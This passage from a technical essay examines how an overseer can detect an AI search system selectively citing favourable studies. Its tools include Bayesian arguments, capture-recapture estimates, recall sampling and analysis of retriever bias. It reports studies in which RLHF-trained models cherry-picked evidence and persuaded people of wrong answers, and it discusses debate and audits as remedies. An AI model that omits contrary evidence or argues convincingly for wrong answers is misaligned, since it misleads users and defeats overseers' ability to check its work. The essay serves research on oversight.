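| 100 times | 98% | 58% | 1.7 to 1 |
| Cites only favorable studies | 100% | 100% | 1 to 1 |

The strength of the citations as evidence thus depends on the selection rule, which the overseer can't see. Even a small suspicion of biased selection makes them much weaker evidence. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 10% chance that the system cites only favorable studies and a 90% chance that it draws at random. The probability of six favorable citations is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.23, or about 0.30, in corpus A and almost exactly 0.10 in corpus B. The citations therefore favor corpus A by 3 to 1 instead of 134,596 to 1.

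More citations would help only a little, because they raise the minimum number of favorable studies in the corpus without limiting the number of unfavorable ones. Ten favorable studies would rule out a corpus that has only six, but not a corpus of 100 studies in which 90 found nothing.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, give a general formula for the range of possibilities when a search can't reach part of a collection. The same reasoning works for studies that the overseer hasn't seen. If the unseen studies make up a share ρ of the corpus, and a share θ of the others are favorable, then the favorable share of the whole corpus lies between

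(1 − ρ) × θ and (1 − ρ) × θ + ρ

Here ρ is 24/30 and θ is 1, so the favorable share is between 20% and 100%. Corpus B is at the bottom of this range. But an overseer who doesn't know how many studies are in the corpus doesn't know ρ either, so the lower end could be anywhere above zero.

### How a search becomes one-sided

The order in which documents appear can lead a system to select favorable studies, even if it has no preference for them. Xiao and colleagues gave a publicly available search agent the same documents on 36 contested claims and changed only their order, so that either supporting or opposing documents came first. They scored each document from −1 (opposes the claim) to 1 (supports it). After the agent had picked two documents, the average score of what it had read differed by 0.58 between the two orders. In 49% of cases, that average pointed in a different direction from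 the average of the whole collection.

The agent's early reading also affected its later searches. By the fourth round, 64% of the paired runs were using different queries, although each pair had started with the same one. These figures are probably worse than they would be for a system that reads dozens of documents instead of two. On questions from medical reviews, where the agents searched for four rounds, the average gap between the two orders was smaller, at 0.24 by one measure and about 0.04 by another.

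Xiao and colleagues can correct for much of this bias, but only with the full list of documents and a log of how likely the agent was to pick each one. The finished report doesn't show whether a bias came from the ranking, the agent's choices or its decision to stop searching.

### Training on human approval

Training can also teach a system to prefer favorable sources when the developer didn't intend it to. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) warned of this. It describes a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI built to search the web and support its answers with quoted passages. People chose the better answer in about 21,500 pairs, mostly written by the model, and the researchers trained a second model to predict these choices. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the second model scored highest. People preferred its answers to those of human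 demonstrators 56% of the time.

In Nakano and colleagues' study, the people comparing answers judged whether the quoted passages supported the claims, and did no research of their own. This made the work easier and their judgments more consistent, but they couldn't mark an answer down for leaving out a study they had never heard of. An answer citing six trials that all show a benefit will probably look better to them than one citing four such trials, two that found no benefit, and a hedged conclusion. Nakano and colleagues warned that their procedure gave models an incentive to "cherry-pick references that they expect labelers to find convincing", and expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions.

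"WebGPT: Browser-assisted question-answering with human feedback" (2021) argued, mostly from incentives, that a model might cherry-pick sources people would find convincing. As an early sign of this, it reported that WebGPT usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. The test used 60 questions about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, worded skeptically, neutrally or as if the belief were true. Questions that assumed the belief seemed to get more inaccurate answers. However, the models rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the wording had no clear effect on which they did. The test was too small to support firm conclusions.

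Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, and there is now better evidence that this can make its wrong answers more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. After RLHF, the model was no more accurate, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% with one reward and from 47% to 70% with another. Rewarding correct answers instead of approval made the model mislead people far less.

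Some of the misleading arguments used passages the model had cherry-picked from the text, while others used invented evidence or subtle fallacies. Wen and colleagues give examples but don't count how often each occurred, so the study supports the general worry better than the specific one about references. They also used a small model and gave evaluators only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, perhaps ten pages. But the evaluators could look up what the model had left out, which an overseer without the corpus can't do.

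*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who compared answers from two AI search systems. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the association was nearly as strong for irrelevant citations (a coefficient of 0.273) as for supporting ones (0.285). These correlations don't show that the citations caused the preference, and a language model judged which citations were irrelevant. Still, a developer who trained a system on such votes could end up rewarding irrelevant citations.

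Experts seem to behave differently. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions, judged by 102 researchers. After adjusting for length and content, they found that increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation made an answer 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while a wider spread of sources made it 1.8 points more likely.

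That preference for diversity does not protect against cherry-picking, because the measure counts only how many different sources an answer cites and how evenly it cites them. An answer that cites six favorable trials once each gets the highest possible score for six citations. Neither study tested whether people notice missing evidence.

### Debate as a remedy

Nakano and colleagues suggested reducing cherry-picking through debate, in which developers train models to find evidence both for and against a claim. In the cold example, one model would cite its six trials, and an opponent would be rewarded for finding trials that showed no benefit. Corpus B contains 24 of these, so the first model could no longer win by leaving them out. The judge wouldn't need to know what was in the corpus, because the opponent would have an incentive to search it.

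This needs an opponent that can search the same corpus well. If both models depend on a retriever that ranks the unfavorable trials too low, neither will find them. The judge also has to weigh the results, because an opponent searching corpus A could still produce six unfavorable trials. The judge would then see six trials on each side, even though the corpus contains 24 favorable trials and six unfavorable ones.

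There is little evidence for debate as a remedy. In 2024, Wen and colleagues listed debate among several ways to help human evaluators, and pointed out that most research on these methods hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. An overseer could also ask a separate system to argue the other side. A good contrary trial found this way would be useful, but the separate system would have its own corpus and selection rule, so failing to find one would prove little.

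### When silence is bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem with sellers who decide what to tell buyers. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) analyzes a simple model in which buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavorable to the product.

Suppose products have a quality from 1 to 10, and each seller can either prove the quality or say nothing. If buyers assumed that silent sellers had average products (5.5), every seller with a 6 or better would disclose it. The remaining silent sellers would have products from 1 to 5, averaging 3, so those with a 4 or 5 would disclose too. This continues until only sellers with the worst products have nothing to gain by disclosing, so buyers are right to treat silence as bad news.

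If the same reasoning worked for AI systems, an overseer could treat every uncited study as unfavorable, and developers would have a strong reason to show everything. But that reasoning depends on buyers knowing that the seller has the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. The explanation economists have since built on is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news.

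*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose quality tests are sometimes inconclusive. The seller announces good results and says nothing about bad ones, so buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one. A seller with a poor product can then pass it off as somewhat better than it is.

An AI system's silence is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the overseer has heard of a large trial of the cold remedy but not its result, and gives even odds that it was favorable. The system retrieves the trial with probability q and cites it only if it is favorable. If the answer doesn't cite the trial, the probability that it was unfavorable is

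0.5/(1 − 0.5q)

An overseer knows of a relevant trial that the system didn't cite, and initially thinks it equally likely to support or contradict the system's answer. If the system cites every supporting trial it retrieves and omits every contradicting one, the probability that the uncited trial contradicts the answer depends on q, the chance that the system retrieved it. If the system certainly retrieved the trial (q = 1), this probability is 100%, as in Milgrom's model. With q = 0.5 it is 67%, and with q = 0.1 it is 53%, barely above the initial 50%. A retrieval log would show whether the model received the trial. The overseer can't do this calculation for a trial they have never heard of.

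Omissions are also hard to interpret because answers are short. A system that cites six studies from corpus A leaves out at least 18 favorable ones, so an overseer who assumed that all 24 uncited studies were unfavorable would be right about corpus B but wrong about at least 18 studies in corpus A. Even an honest system that has found 30 favorable studies and no others can't prove to an outsider that there were no others, whereas Milgrom's seller can prove that a product is good.

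### Undisclosed interests

An answer can also leave out something important about a source it does cite. If the remedy's manufacturer paid for study C, the sentence "Adults recover about a day sooner" may be accurate and well supported, but a reader would want to know who paid.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, propose checking for this with four judgments about each source:

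- whether it has a relationship to the subject of the question, such as ownership or sponsorship
- whether the answer adopts its claim
- whether the relationship affects how a reader should interpret the claim
- whether the answer discloses the relationship

The auditor records an omission if the first three answers are yes and the last is no. If any of the four is unknown, the result is "unresolved". So an auditor can't record study C as independent just because a search found no tie to the manufacturer.

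The rule is strict and leaves 65 of the 81 possible combinations of yes, no and unknown unresolved. An auditor could settle 50 of these immediately, for example when the answer doesn't adopt the source's claim and the other judgments no longer matter. Zhou and colleagues accept this because they want a complete record for every resolved case. So far they have tested only whether their software follows the rule on artificial records, which it does. It is still unknown how reliably people or models could make the four judgments about real web pages.

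*Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pilot that gives a rough idea of how many pages might need such a review. Two reviewers assessed 200 real pages for 20 queries, rating each page's incentives, advocacy, lack of disclosure and apparent independence. Of the 186 pages they could score, 72 (39%) reached the threshold for review. The share was 55% for both product recommendations and software comparisons, 24% for politics, and 20% for a group of topics that included health and finance. Only one person rated each page and the queries weren't a random sample, so these figures don't estimate how common the problem is on the web.

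Financial interests are easier to check from outside than missing studies, because ownership records and funding statements exist independently of the AI system. They can also hint at selection: if the manufacturer had paid for all six cited trials, the overseer would have good reason to look for others. But the system might not be at fault, since the manufacturer could have published only its successful trials. In that case the selection happened before any document reached the corpus, and even an answer that accurately represented the corpus would be too favorable.

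### One-sided answers

The most visible sign of selection is an answer that presents only one side. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, measured this in public AI search and research tools in August 2025. It used 168 debate questions based on ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of contested issues. Each question was worded to favor one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model split each answer into statements and labeled each statement as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement on each side. A one-sided answer also counted as overconfident if its language was at the most confident of five levels.

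| System | One-sided | Overconfident | Statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Copilot | 49% | 30% | 11 |
| You.com | 52% | 19% | 14 |
| GPT-5 deep research | 55% | 15% | 142 |
| You.com deep research | 63% | 20% | 53 |
| Perplexity deep research | 63% | 6% | 30 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 70% | 16% | 35 |
| Gemini deep research | 80% | 11% | 24 |
| Perplexity | 83% | 82% | 19 |
| GPT-4.5 with web search | 90% | 71% | 12 |
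| Copilot Think Deeper | 95% | 0% | 37 |

Another You.com mode, ARI, listed about 199 sources per answer and gave no one-sided answers. The other deep research tools used less confident language than most of the ordinary search tools but were about as one-sided.

The percentages are hard to compare because a single statement on the other side keeps an answer from being counted as one-sided, and long answers have more chances to include one. If 5% of a system's statements went against the question's slant, independently of each other, 54% of its 12-statement answers would be one-sided, but fewer than 0.1% of its 142-statement answers would be. The 55% for GPT-5 deep research is therefore more striking than the 49% for Bing Copilot, because GPT-5's answers are longer. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared the language model's judgments with people's on how confident answers sounded and whether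 sources supported statements, but they report no such comparison for the labels behind the one-sided rates.

In their clearest example, GPT-5 deep research mostly argued for a ban on bottled water when asked why we should ban it, and mostly argued against one when asked why we should not. The web hadn't changed between the two questions, so the difference came from the system's response to the wording. An overseer can likewise ask why the cold remedy works and then why it doesn't. If the second answer cites good trials that the first left out, the overseer has found some of the missing evidence. However, a system that gives a one-sided answer may just be following instructions, because a question about why we should ban bottled water asks for only one side.

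Sometimes the evidence is one-sided. An answer about whether smoking causes lung cancer shouldn't include a case against it for the sake of balance. ProCon chooses questions with two serious sides, so it is reasonable to expect answers to those questions to cover both. But DeepTRACE doesn't assess whether an answer is right or whether its balance matches the evidence. An answer that cites six favorable trials from corpus B and mentions one unfavorable trial would count as two-sided, even though the corpus has 24 unfavorable trials.

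How suspicious an overseer should be of a one-sided answer depends on the corpus. Suppose the overseer initially thinks the system is equally likely to draw studies at random or to cite only favorable ones. If the corpus is B, six favorable citations make it practically certain that the system cites only favorable studies. If the corpus is A, they raise the probability from 50% to 82%. If 27 of 30 studies are favorable, the probability rises only to 67%. If all 30 are favorable, it stays at 50%, because a system drawing at random would also cite six favorable studies.

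## Estimating the missing evidence with a search of one's own

An overseer who can't see the corpus can still search the public literature and list the studies that the answer left out. Under some strong assumptions, the overseer can also estimate how many more studies both this search and the system's search missed.

### Searching for the other side

The overseer should decide what counts as relevant before seeing any results, since it is tempting to reject inconvenient studies afterwards. A reasonable procedure is:

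1. Write down what counts as a relevant study. For the cold remedy, this could be any controlled trial of the remedy in people with colds, whatever it measured. The same rule applies to the studies the system cited.
2. Write a query for the opposite conclusion, such as the remedy's name with "no better than placebo". Also write a neutral query that names only the remedy and the illness.
3. Run both queries with tools that work differently from the system's search and from each other, such as a medical database with keyword search and the reference list of a recent review.
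4. Merge copies of the same study, since a trial can appear as a preprint, a conference abstract and a journal article.
5. For each study, record which query and tool found it, what it concluded and whether the system cited it.

Using several tools helps because one can miss records that another returns. In *The Role of Google Scholar in Evidence Reviews*, Google Scholar returned only 10–67% of the records that Web of Science did. A tool can also have a study in its database without showing it in the results. *The comparative recall of Google Scholar versus PubMed in identical searches* looked for 541 studies that medical reviews had included. Google Scholar had 98% of them, but only 72% appeared among the first 1,000 results, the most that users can view. PubMed had 91%, and the searches found 68%.

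Even professional searches miss relevant references. According to *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews*, Embase, MEDLINE and Web of Science together find about 96% of the references across many reviews, but for any single review, they have a 30% chance of missing more than 5%.

Suppose the search turns up a large, careful trial that found no benefit. The overseer then knows that the answer omitted important evidence, which may be all a reader deciding whether to take the remedy needs to know. But this doesn't show whether the system had access to the trial. The publisher may have withheld it from AI answers, the retriever may have ranked it too low, or the model may have read it and left it out.

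One way to test for access is to ask the system about the trial by name. In *Random Sampling from a Search Engine's Index*, Bar-Yossef and Gurevich (2008) similarly tested whether ordinary search engines had a page by searching for its address in two ways and then for up to five phrases of 8 to 14 words from its text. An engine had the page if it appeared in the first 100 results, but might also have had it if it didn't, since the test missed 5% of pages that had just come from Google's own results. With an AI system the test probably misses more, because the model rewrites the query before it reaches the index.

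### Estimating what both searches missed

Suppose the overseer's neutral search finds 15 relevant studies, including three of the six that the system cited. If the search finds about half of all relevant studies, as it did of the system's, there are about 30 in total.

This method is called capture–recapture. Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord, and biologists still catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. If the system found N_A studies, the overseer found N_B, and N_AB were the same, then

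N ≈ N_A × N_B / N_AB

missed by both ≈ (N_A − N_AB) × (N_B − N_AB) / N_AB

For the cold remedy, N is 6 × 15/3 = 30. The two searches found 18 different studies between them, so they missed 3 × 12/3 = 12.

These formulas give no idea of how far off they might be. Webster and Kemp (2013), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, derived the exact mean and standard deviation (σ) of the number missed. They assumed that both parties look for a fixed number of items, that every item is equally likely to turn up, and that every possible total was equally plausible beforehand:

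mean missed = (N_A − N_AB + 1) × (N_B − N_AB + 1) / (N_AB − 2)

σ² = mean missed × (N_A − 1) × (N_B − 1) / ((N_AB − 2) × (N_AB − 3))

The mean exists only if the searches share more than two items, and the standard deviation only if they share more than three.

The table applies the formulas to three cases in which the true total is 30. In the first, the overseer has only the citations. In the other two, a retrieval log shows that the system received 12 relevant studies. The last column assumes that the overseer's search tools resemble the system's, so both tend to find the same studies.

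| | Citations only | With a log | With a log, similar tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known from the system | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Found by the overseer | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Shared | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Estimated total | 30 | 30 | 18 |
| Missed, simple formula | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| Missed, exact mean | 52 | 17.5 | 2.3 |
| Standard deviation | undefined | 15 | 2.5 |
| Range with about 90% of the probability | 5–160 | 3–44 | 0–7 |
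| Actually missed | 12 | 9 | 13 |

With only the citations, the simple formula happens to be right, but the overseer couldn't know that. The exact mean is more than four times as high because an overlap of three is also compatible with a very large total. The probability of a total falls roughly with its cube, so a total twice as large is about an eighth as likely. As a result, the mean is finite but the standard deviation is infinite. From three shared studies, the overseer can conclude that both searches probably missed at least five others, and possibly a great many.

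The log helps a good deal because it raises the overlap to six. The range of 3 to 44 is still wide, but an overseer could reasonably conclude that the evidence is incomplete.

The mean also depends on how the two parties searched. An overseer who looks for every study and finds only 15 has some evidence that there aren't thousands. Webster and Kemp give a formula for when one party searches this way and the other stops at a fixed number. This case probably fits an AI system best, since it tends to cite a handful of sources however many exist. For the case with only citations, the formula gives a mean of 26 missed studies instead of 52. If both parties had tried to find everything, the mean would be about 17. If the overseer had also considered large totals less plausible from the start, it could be as low as 10.

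Small counting mistakes also matter when the overlap is small. If the overseer failed to notice that a preprint and a journal article were the same trial, the overlap might fall from three to two, and the estimated total would rise from 30 to 45. The rule for relevance has a similar effect. Study F measured only sore throats, so a rule that required trials to measure how long colds last would exclude it. The estimate would then be 25 if the overseer's search had missed study F, or 35 if the search had found it.

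### Why the estimate is usually too low

The results with similar tools are the most worrying in the table, because they look precise and are wrong. The two searches missed 13 studies, but the formula puts the chance of 13 or more at under 1%. If the searches had been independent, they would have shared about 12 × 15/30 = 6 studies. They shared ten, which shrinks the estimate in proportion:

estimated total = true total × (overlap expected by chance / actual overlap) = 30 × 6/10 = 18

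This error is likely even when the tools differ, because some studies are easier to find than others. Almost any search will return a large trial in a famous journal with a clear abstract and many citations, while a small trial in an obscure journal may not come up at all. Both searches therefore find the prominent studies, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If both use learned retrievers, they may share other biases too.

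Loe and Jensen (2018), in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture*, compare prominent papers to "trap-happy" animals, which biologists catch again and again, and treat the resulting estimate as a lower bound. They also note that the method is useless if two search engines return almost the same papers, because using both amounts to using one. Webster and Kemp consider a lower bound better than nothing, but warn that the method fails worst when one group of items is much harder to find than the rest. Studies that found no benefit could easily be such a group.

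The estimate can also be too high. Suppose the system is searching corpus B, where only the six studies it cited are favorable. The overseer finds 15 studies in each of these searches, but the estimates are very different:

| Wording of the overseer's query | Favorable studies found | Other studies found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the system's | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Neutral | 3 | 12 | 30 |
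| For the opposite conclusion | 1 | 14 | 90 |

An overseer who copies the system's wording would conclude that no studies are missing, although 15 are. The query for the opposite conclusion finds omitted studies well but gives a poor estimate of their number, because it is written to avoid the studies the system cited. The overseer should therefore use it to look for contrary evidence and base the estimate only on the neutral query.

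The neutral query gives the right total even though the system's selection of studies was very biased, because only one of the two searches has to be equally likely to find each study. The overseer can improve only their own search. But the estimate assumes that this search found half of the unfavorable studies, as it did with the favorable ones, and the overlap can't confirm this because the system cited no unfavorable studies.

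*Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, which covers the use of capture–recapture to count deaths at work, cites earlier research for the point that nobody can directly test whether the sources are independent or whether every case is equally likely to appear in them. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, since a third can show that the first two overlap too much. For the cold remedy, the third could be a published review. Banks and Said (2006), in *Data Mining in Electronic Commerce*, suggested using several search engines in this way for a single query. But a third source doesn't help with studies that all three are bad at finding.

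Another option is to estimate only part of the total. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016), in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*, estimate how many members of a population have more than some minimum chance of capture, because earlier research suggested that the full total can't be estimated reliably when some members are harder to catch than others. They tried this on data about snowshoe hares. An overseer could similarly estimate how many studies a reasonably thorough search should find, which is arguably what one can fairly expect of an AI system.

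Capture–recapture has appeared to work well in some real literature searches. Loe and Jensen took two 2007 reviews of research on finding communities in networks, chosen because the later one didn't cite the earlier. The reviews cited 43 and 55 relevant papers, with 20 in common, which gives an estimated total of 118. A much longer review from 2010 cited 112 papers from the same period. The agreement is encouraging, but it could be partly luck, because the longer review surely missed some papers too.

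In an example from Webster and Kemp, one author of a medical review had found 177 relevant papers, another 265, and both had found 171 of them. The estimated number that both had missed was about four. However, both were going through the same list of some 8,000 papers, so the estimate doesn't cover papers that weren't on the list.

### Measuring a search engine through its query box

The same idea can estimate how much of the literature a search engine covers, which matters to an overseer judging a whole system rather than one answer. Khabsa and Giles (2014), in *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, used Google Scholar and Microsoft Academic Search to collect the papers that cite 150 well-known articles. Microsoft had about 42% of the papers that Google Scholar listed. If it also had 42% of all English documents, then its collection of about 48 million implies a total of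 48/0.42, or about 114 million, of which Google Scholar had about 87%.

Khabsa and Giles call their total a lower bound because a document in one engine is more likely than average to be in the other. Using other methods, Orduna-Malea, Ayllón and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Methods for estimating the size of Google Scholar* that Google Scholar alone held 160–165 million documents. This figure is much higher, but the two aren't directly comparable, since Khabsa and Giles counted only English documents and did so more than a year earlier.

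Comparing general web indexes requires a random sample of pages from an engine that shows only its top results. Bharat and Broder's early method sent random queries and picked a random result from each. This favors long pages because they match more queries. When Bar-Yossef and Gurevich tested the method on an engine they had built, more than half of the sample came from the longest tenth of the documents.

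They corrected for this by counting how many of their possible queries each page matched and giving pages that matched more queries a lower weight. For example, suppose an engine holds 100 documents, and the only two possible queries return 99 and 2 of them, with one document in common. The sampler picks a query with probability proportional to its number of results, then picks one of those results at random. If it picks the shared document, it keeps it only half the time, because either query could have led to it. Every document then has the same chance of being sampled.

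In spring 2006, Bar-Yossef and Gurevich used this method on Google, MSN Search and Yahoo. They estimated that MSN had 37% of Google's pages and Yahoo had 46%, so a page missing from one engine could easily be in another. The margin of error was 4.5 percentage points, plus up to 17 points for remaining bias. In *Efficient Search Engine Measurements* (2010), they developed a more efficient method that removes one source of this bias.

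An overseer of an AI system would find this hard to copy. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich sent each engine at least 370,000 queries and could see up to 1,000 results for most of them, while a chatbot shows a few citations per question and chooses its own queries.

A simpler way to estimate the size of an engine's index is to compare how many results it reports for common words with how often those words occur in a known collection. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) used this method on Google's index, averaging over many words because each gave a noisy estimate. But the counts from Google's service for developers were about twice as high as those on its website, so using them instead would double the estimate.

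### Sampling the documents that the system didn't retrieve

If the overseer can draw documents from the corpus, a more direct method is to read a random sample of the documents the search didn't return. Lawyers already use this method in lawsuits, where one side may have to search its own files and hand over everything relevant. The other side, much like an overseer, sees what the search returned but not the rest of the files.

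The aim is to estimate the search's recall, which is the share of all relevant documents that it found. (Citation recall, by contrast, is about how many of an answer's statements have support.) If R₁ relevant documents are in the retrieved part and R₀ in the rest, then

recall = R₁ / (R₁ + R₀)

In an example from *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012), a search returns 2,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant. Another 3,000 relevant documents are among the 100,000 it didn't return, so recall is 25%. A reviewer who doesn't know this reads a sample of 100 documents from each group. If the sample from the documents the search didn't return contains three relevant ones, which is the average, the reviewer correctly estimates that 3% of the 100,000 are relevant. But if it contains only one, the estimated recall is about 50%, and if it contains none, which happens about 5%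 of the time, the estimate is 100%.

Because of this skew, the average estimate in the example is 31%, which is too high. Webber points out that people evaluating their own search have a perverse incentive to read fewer documents, since a small sample is less likely to turn up anything they missed. An overseer should therefore set the sample size and ask for a range instead of a single figure. The method Webber recommends produces a range even if the sample contains no relevant documents.

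Relevant documents are usually much rarer than in this example. If there were 24 unretrieved cold studies among 100,000 documents, a random sample of 100 would miss all of them 98% of the time. The overseer can improve the odds of finding some by dividing the corpus into groups and reading more from the promising ones, such as documents that mention the remedy but ranked too low for the system to retrieve. The overseer then has to scale up the estimate for each group by that group's size.

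### Whether recall affects the quality of answers

Some recent results suggest that systems often give equally good answers with half the evidence, in which case the missing evidence would not matter much. *ANN Search* (2026) gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, ten passages per question and replaced up to six of them with the next-best matches. Recall fell from 100% to as low as 40%, but the answers' grades, assigned by a language model, fell by at most 1.5% across five datasets.

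In that experiment, however, recall means the share of the ten passages closest to the query that the search returned, whether or not they were relevant. The passages that replaced the missing ones were nearly as close and probably contained much the same information. The experiment shows that developers can often save computing power with a less exact search, but it doesn't test what happens when a search misses the studies on one side of a question.

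Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025), in *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?*, counted relevant documents. They compared scores for a search with the quality of the answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from its results. One score, F, combines recall with the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, so it requires knowing how many relevant documents exist. Another, T, doesn't:

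T = (1 − α) × relevant documents retrieved − α × share of retrieved documents that are irrelevant

Here α sets how heavily irrelevant documents count. T predicted answer quality about as well as F overall, though it did better on scientific abstracts and worse on one set of web search questions. A developer can therefore compare searches without knowing which relevant documents each one missed, at least for questions like those tested, which had only 2 to 15 relevant documents each.

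Other results show that missing evidence can make answers much less accurate. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested a method for finding more complete evidence in an AI agent's stored memories. The new method improved accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points when the older method had already found all the evidence needed for an answer, by 22 points when the older method had found part of it, and by 47.5 points when it had found none.

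Finding a document also isn't enough if the model never reads the important part. In *Recall Is Not Enough*, Bala (2026) studied systems that can pass only a short extract of what they retrieve to the model. Answer quality correlated more strongly with whether the correct answer appeared in the extract (0.50) than with recall (0.31). Even when the search had found every necessary document, the answer's exact wording was missing from the extract 27% of the time, though some of these extracts gave the answer in other words. Extracts were limited to 160 tokens, or roughly 120 words, so the problem is probably smaller in systems that read whole pages.

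Most of the questions in these studies have a definite answer that one or a few good documents can supply, but whether a remedy works depends on the balance of many studies. *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* is closer to the second case. It simulated medical reviews that search only PubMed, and warns that such shortcuts may change the results. The simulation assumed that reviewers would find every study in PubMed, so real shortcuts probably miss more studies.

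For questions like this, it matters most which studies are missing. Suppose again that six of 30 studies favor the cold remedy. A system that retrieves 12 of the 30 has a recall of 40%. If it retrieves them at random, on average 20% of the studies it reads will favor the remedy, the same share as in the corpus. If it retrieves the six favorable studies and six of the others, half will.

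## What changes when the retriever is learned

How a system's retriever scores the 30 cold studies largely determines which ones it retrieves. If the retriever learned its scoring from examples, only experiments can show which features raise a study's score. Recent experiments have found several that have little to do with the quality of the evidence.

### Three studies scored two ways

Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive BM25 from a probabilistic model of relevance. The usual version adds up one term for each word in the query:

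score = sum of IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × length/average length))

Here f is how often the word occurs in the document. The setting k controls how quickly repetitions stop adding to the score, and b controls how much long documents lose. Common values are 1.2 and 0.75. IDF (inverse document frequency) gives rare words more weight. If n of the N documents in the corpus contain the word, then

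IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5))

Suppose a corpus has 10,000 documents with an average length of 200 words. The remedy's name occurs in 30 of them and "cold" in 1,000, so the name has an IDF of 5.79 and "cold" 2.30. For a query consisting of these two words, three studies would score as follows:

| Study | Length | Uses of the name | Uses of "cold" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 200 words | 3 | 2 | 9.10 + 3.17 = 12.27 |
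| Q, which writes "acute nasopharyngitis" | 200 words | 3 | 0 | 9.10 |
| R | 400 words | 3 | 2 | 7.50 + 2.47 = 9.97 |

BM25 has biases. Study R loses more than two points for being long, and study Q ranks last because of its vocabulary. The formula also ignores word order and trial quality. But these biases are predictable. For example, study Q would score the same as P if it contained the word "cold" twice.

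A dense retriever compares embeddings instead, usually by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the query is (0.8, 0.6) and study P is (0.6, 0.8), P scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. If study Q is (0.96, 0.28), it scores 0.77 + 0.17 = 0.94, so Q, which BM25 ranked last, now scores almost as high as P. The arithmetic is even simpler than BM25's, but a reader can't tell from the pair (0.96, 0.28) why the network assigned those numbers to Q.

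| | BM25 | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effect of an edit | Usually possible from the formula | Requires running the network on the new text |
| Explaining a score | Each word's share is visible | The numbers have no readable meaning |
| Repeating a search | Requires the documents and two settings | Requires the documents and the exact version of the network |
| Retraining | Doesn't apply | Can reorder results although no document has changed |

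### The same documents after retraining

Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, show how much retraining can change a retriever. They had GPT-4o-mini write questions about Wikipedia articles, each answerable from only the first, middle or last third of the article, and kept those for which three other models agreed on the answer's location. They then trained four retrievers from each of eight pretrained language models. Three of the four each used questions about a different third of the articles' text, and the fourth used an equal mix. They trained each retriever on about 41,000 examples.

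All eight models came to favor whichever part of the document their training had emphasized. These are the scores of one of them, Qwen3-0.6B, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards ranking the right document near the top:

| Location of the answer | Trained on beginnings | Trained on endings |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the passage | 0.672 | 0.415 |
| Far into the passage | 0.407 | 0.702 |

If a trial report says only in its last paragraph that the remedy didn't help children, one version of this retriever would probably find the report for a question about children, while the other could easily miss it. The effect should be weaker in systems that split documents into short passages. The models were also small, with at most 1.1 billion parameters.

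Training on the equal mix reduced the sensitivity to position by 56–87% compared with the worst one-sided version, with little or no loss in average quality. But developers may not notice that they need balanced training. On three standard benchmarks, the versions trained on beginnings averaged 0.393 and the balanced ones 0.345, because two of the three benchmarks have most of their evidence near the start. A developer who picks the retriever with the best score would therefore pick a biased one. MS MARCO, a collection of search questions that many developers train on, is skewed the same way. BM25 is largely unaffected by position, since moving a paragraph doesn't change any word counts.

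Retraining can also reverse a retriever's preference between human and machine text. Earlier research had reported that dense retrievers favor text written by language models over human text with the same meaning. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, tested this by mixing human-written documents with rewrites by Llama 2. Before any training on labeled examples, the retriever Contriever ranked the human version first for 23.5% of 7,830 questions and the machine version first for 19.6%. After training on MS MARCO, it ranked the human version first for 25.9% and the machine version first for 32.5%. Other retrievers without such training had mixed preferences. For example, E5 favored human text on these questions and machine text on a set of scientific claims.

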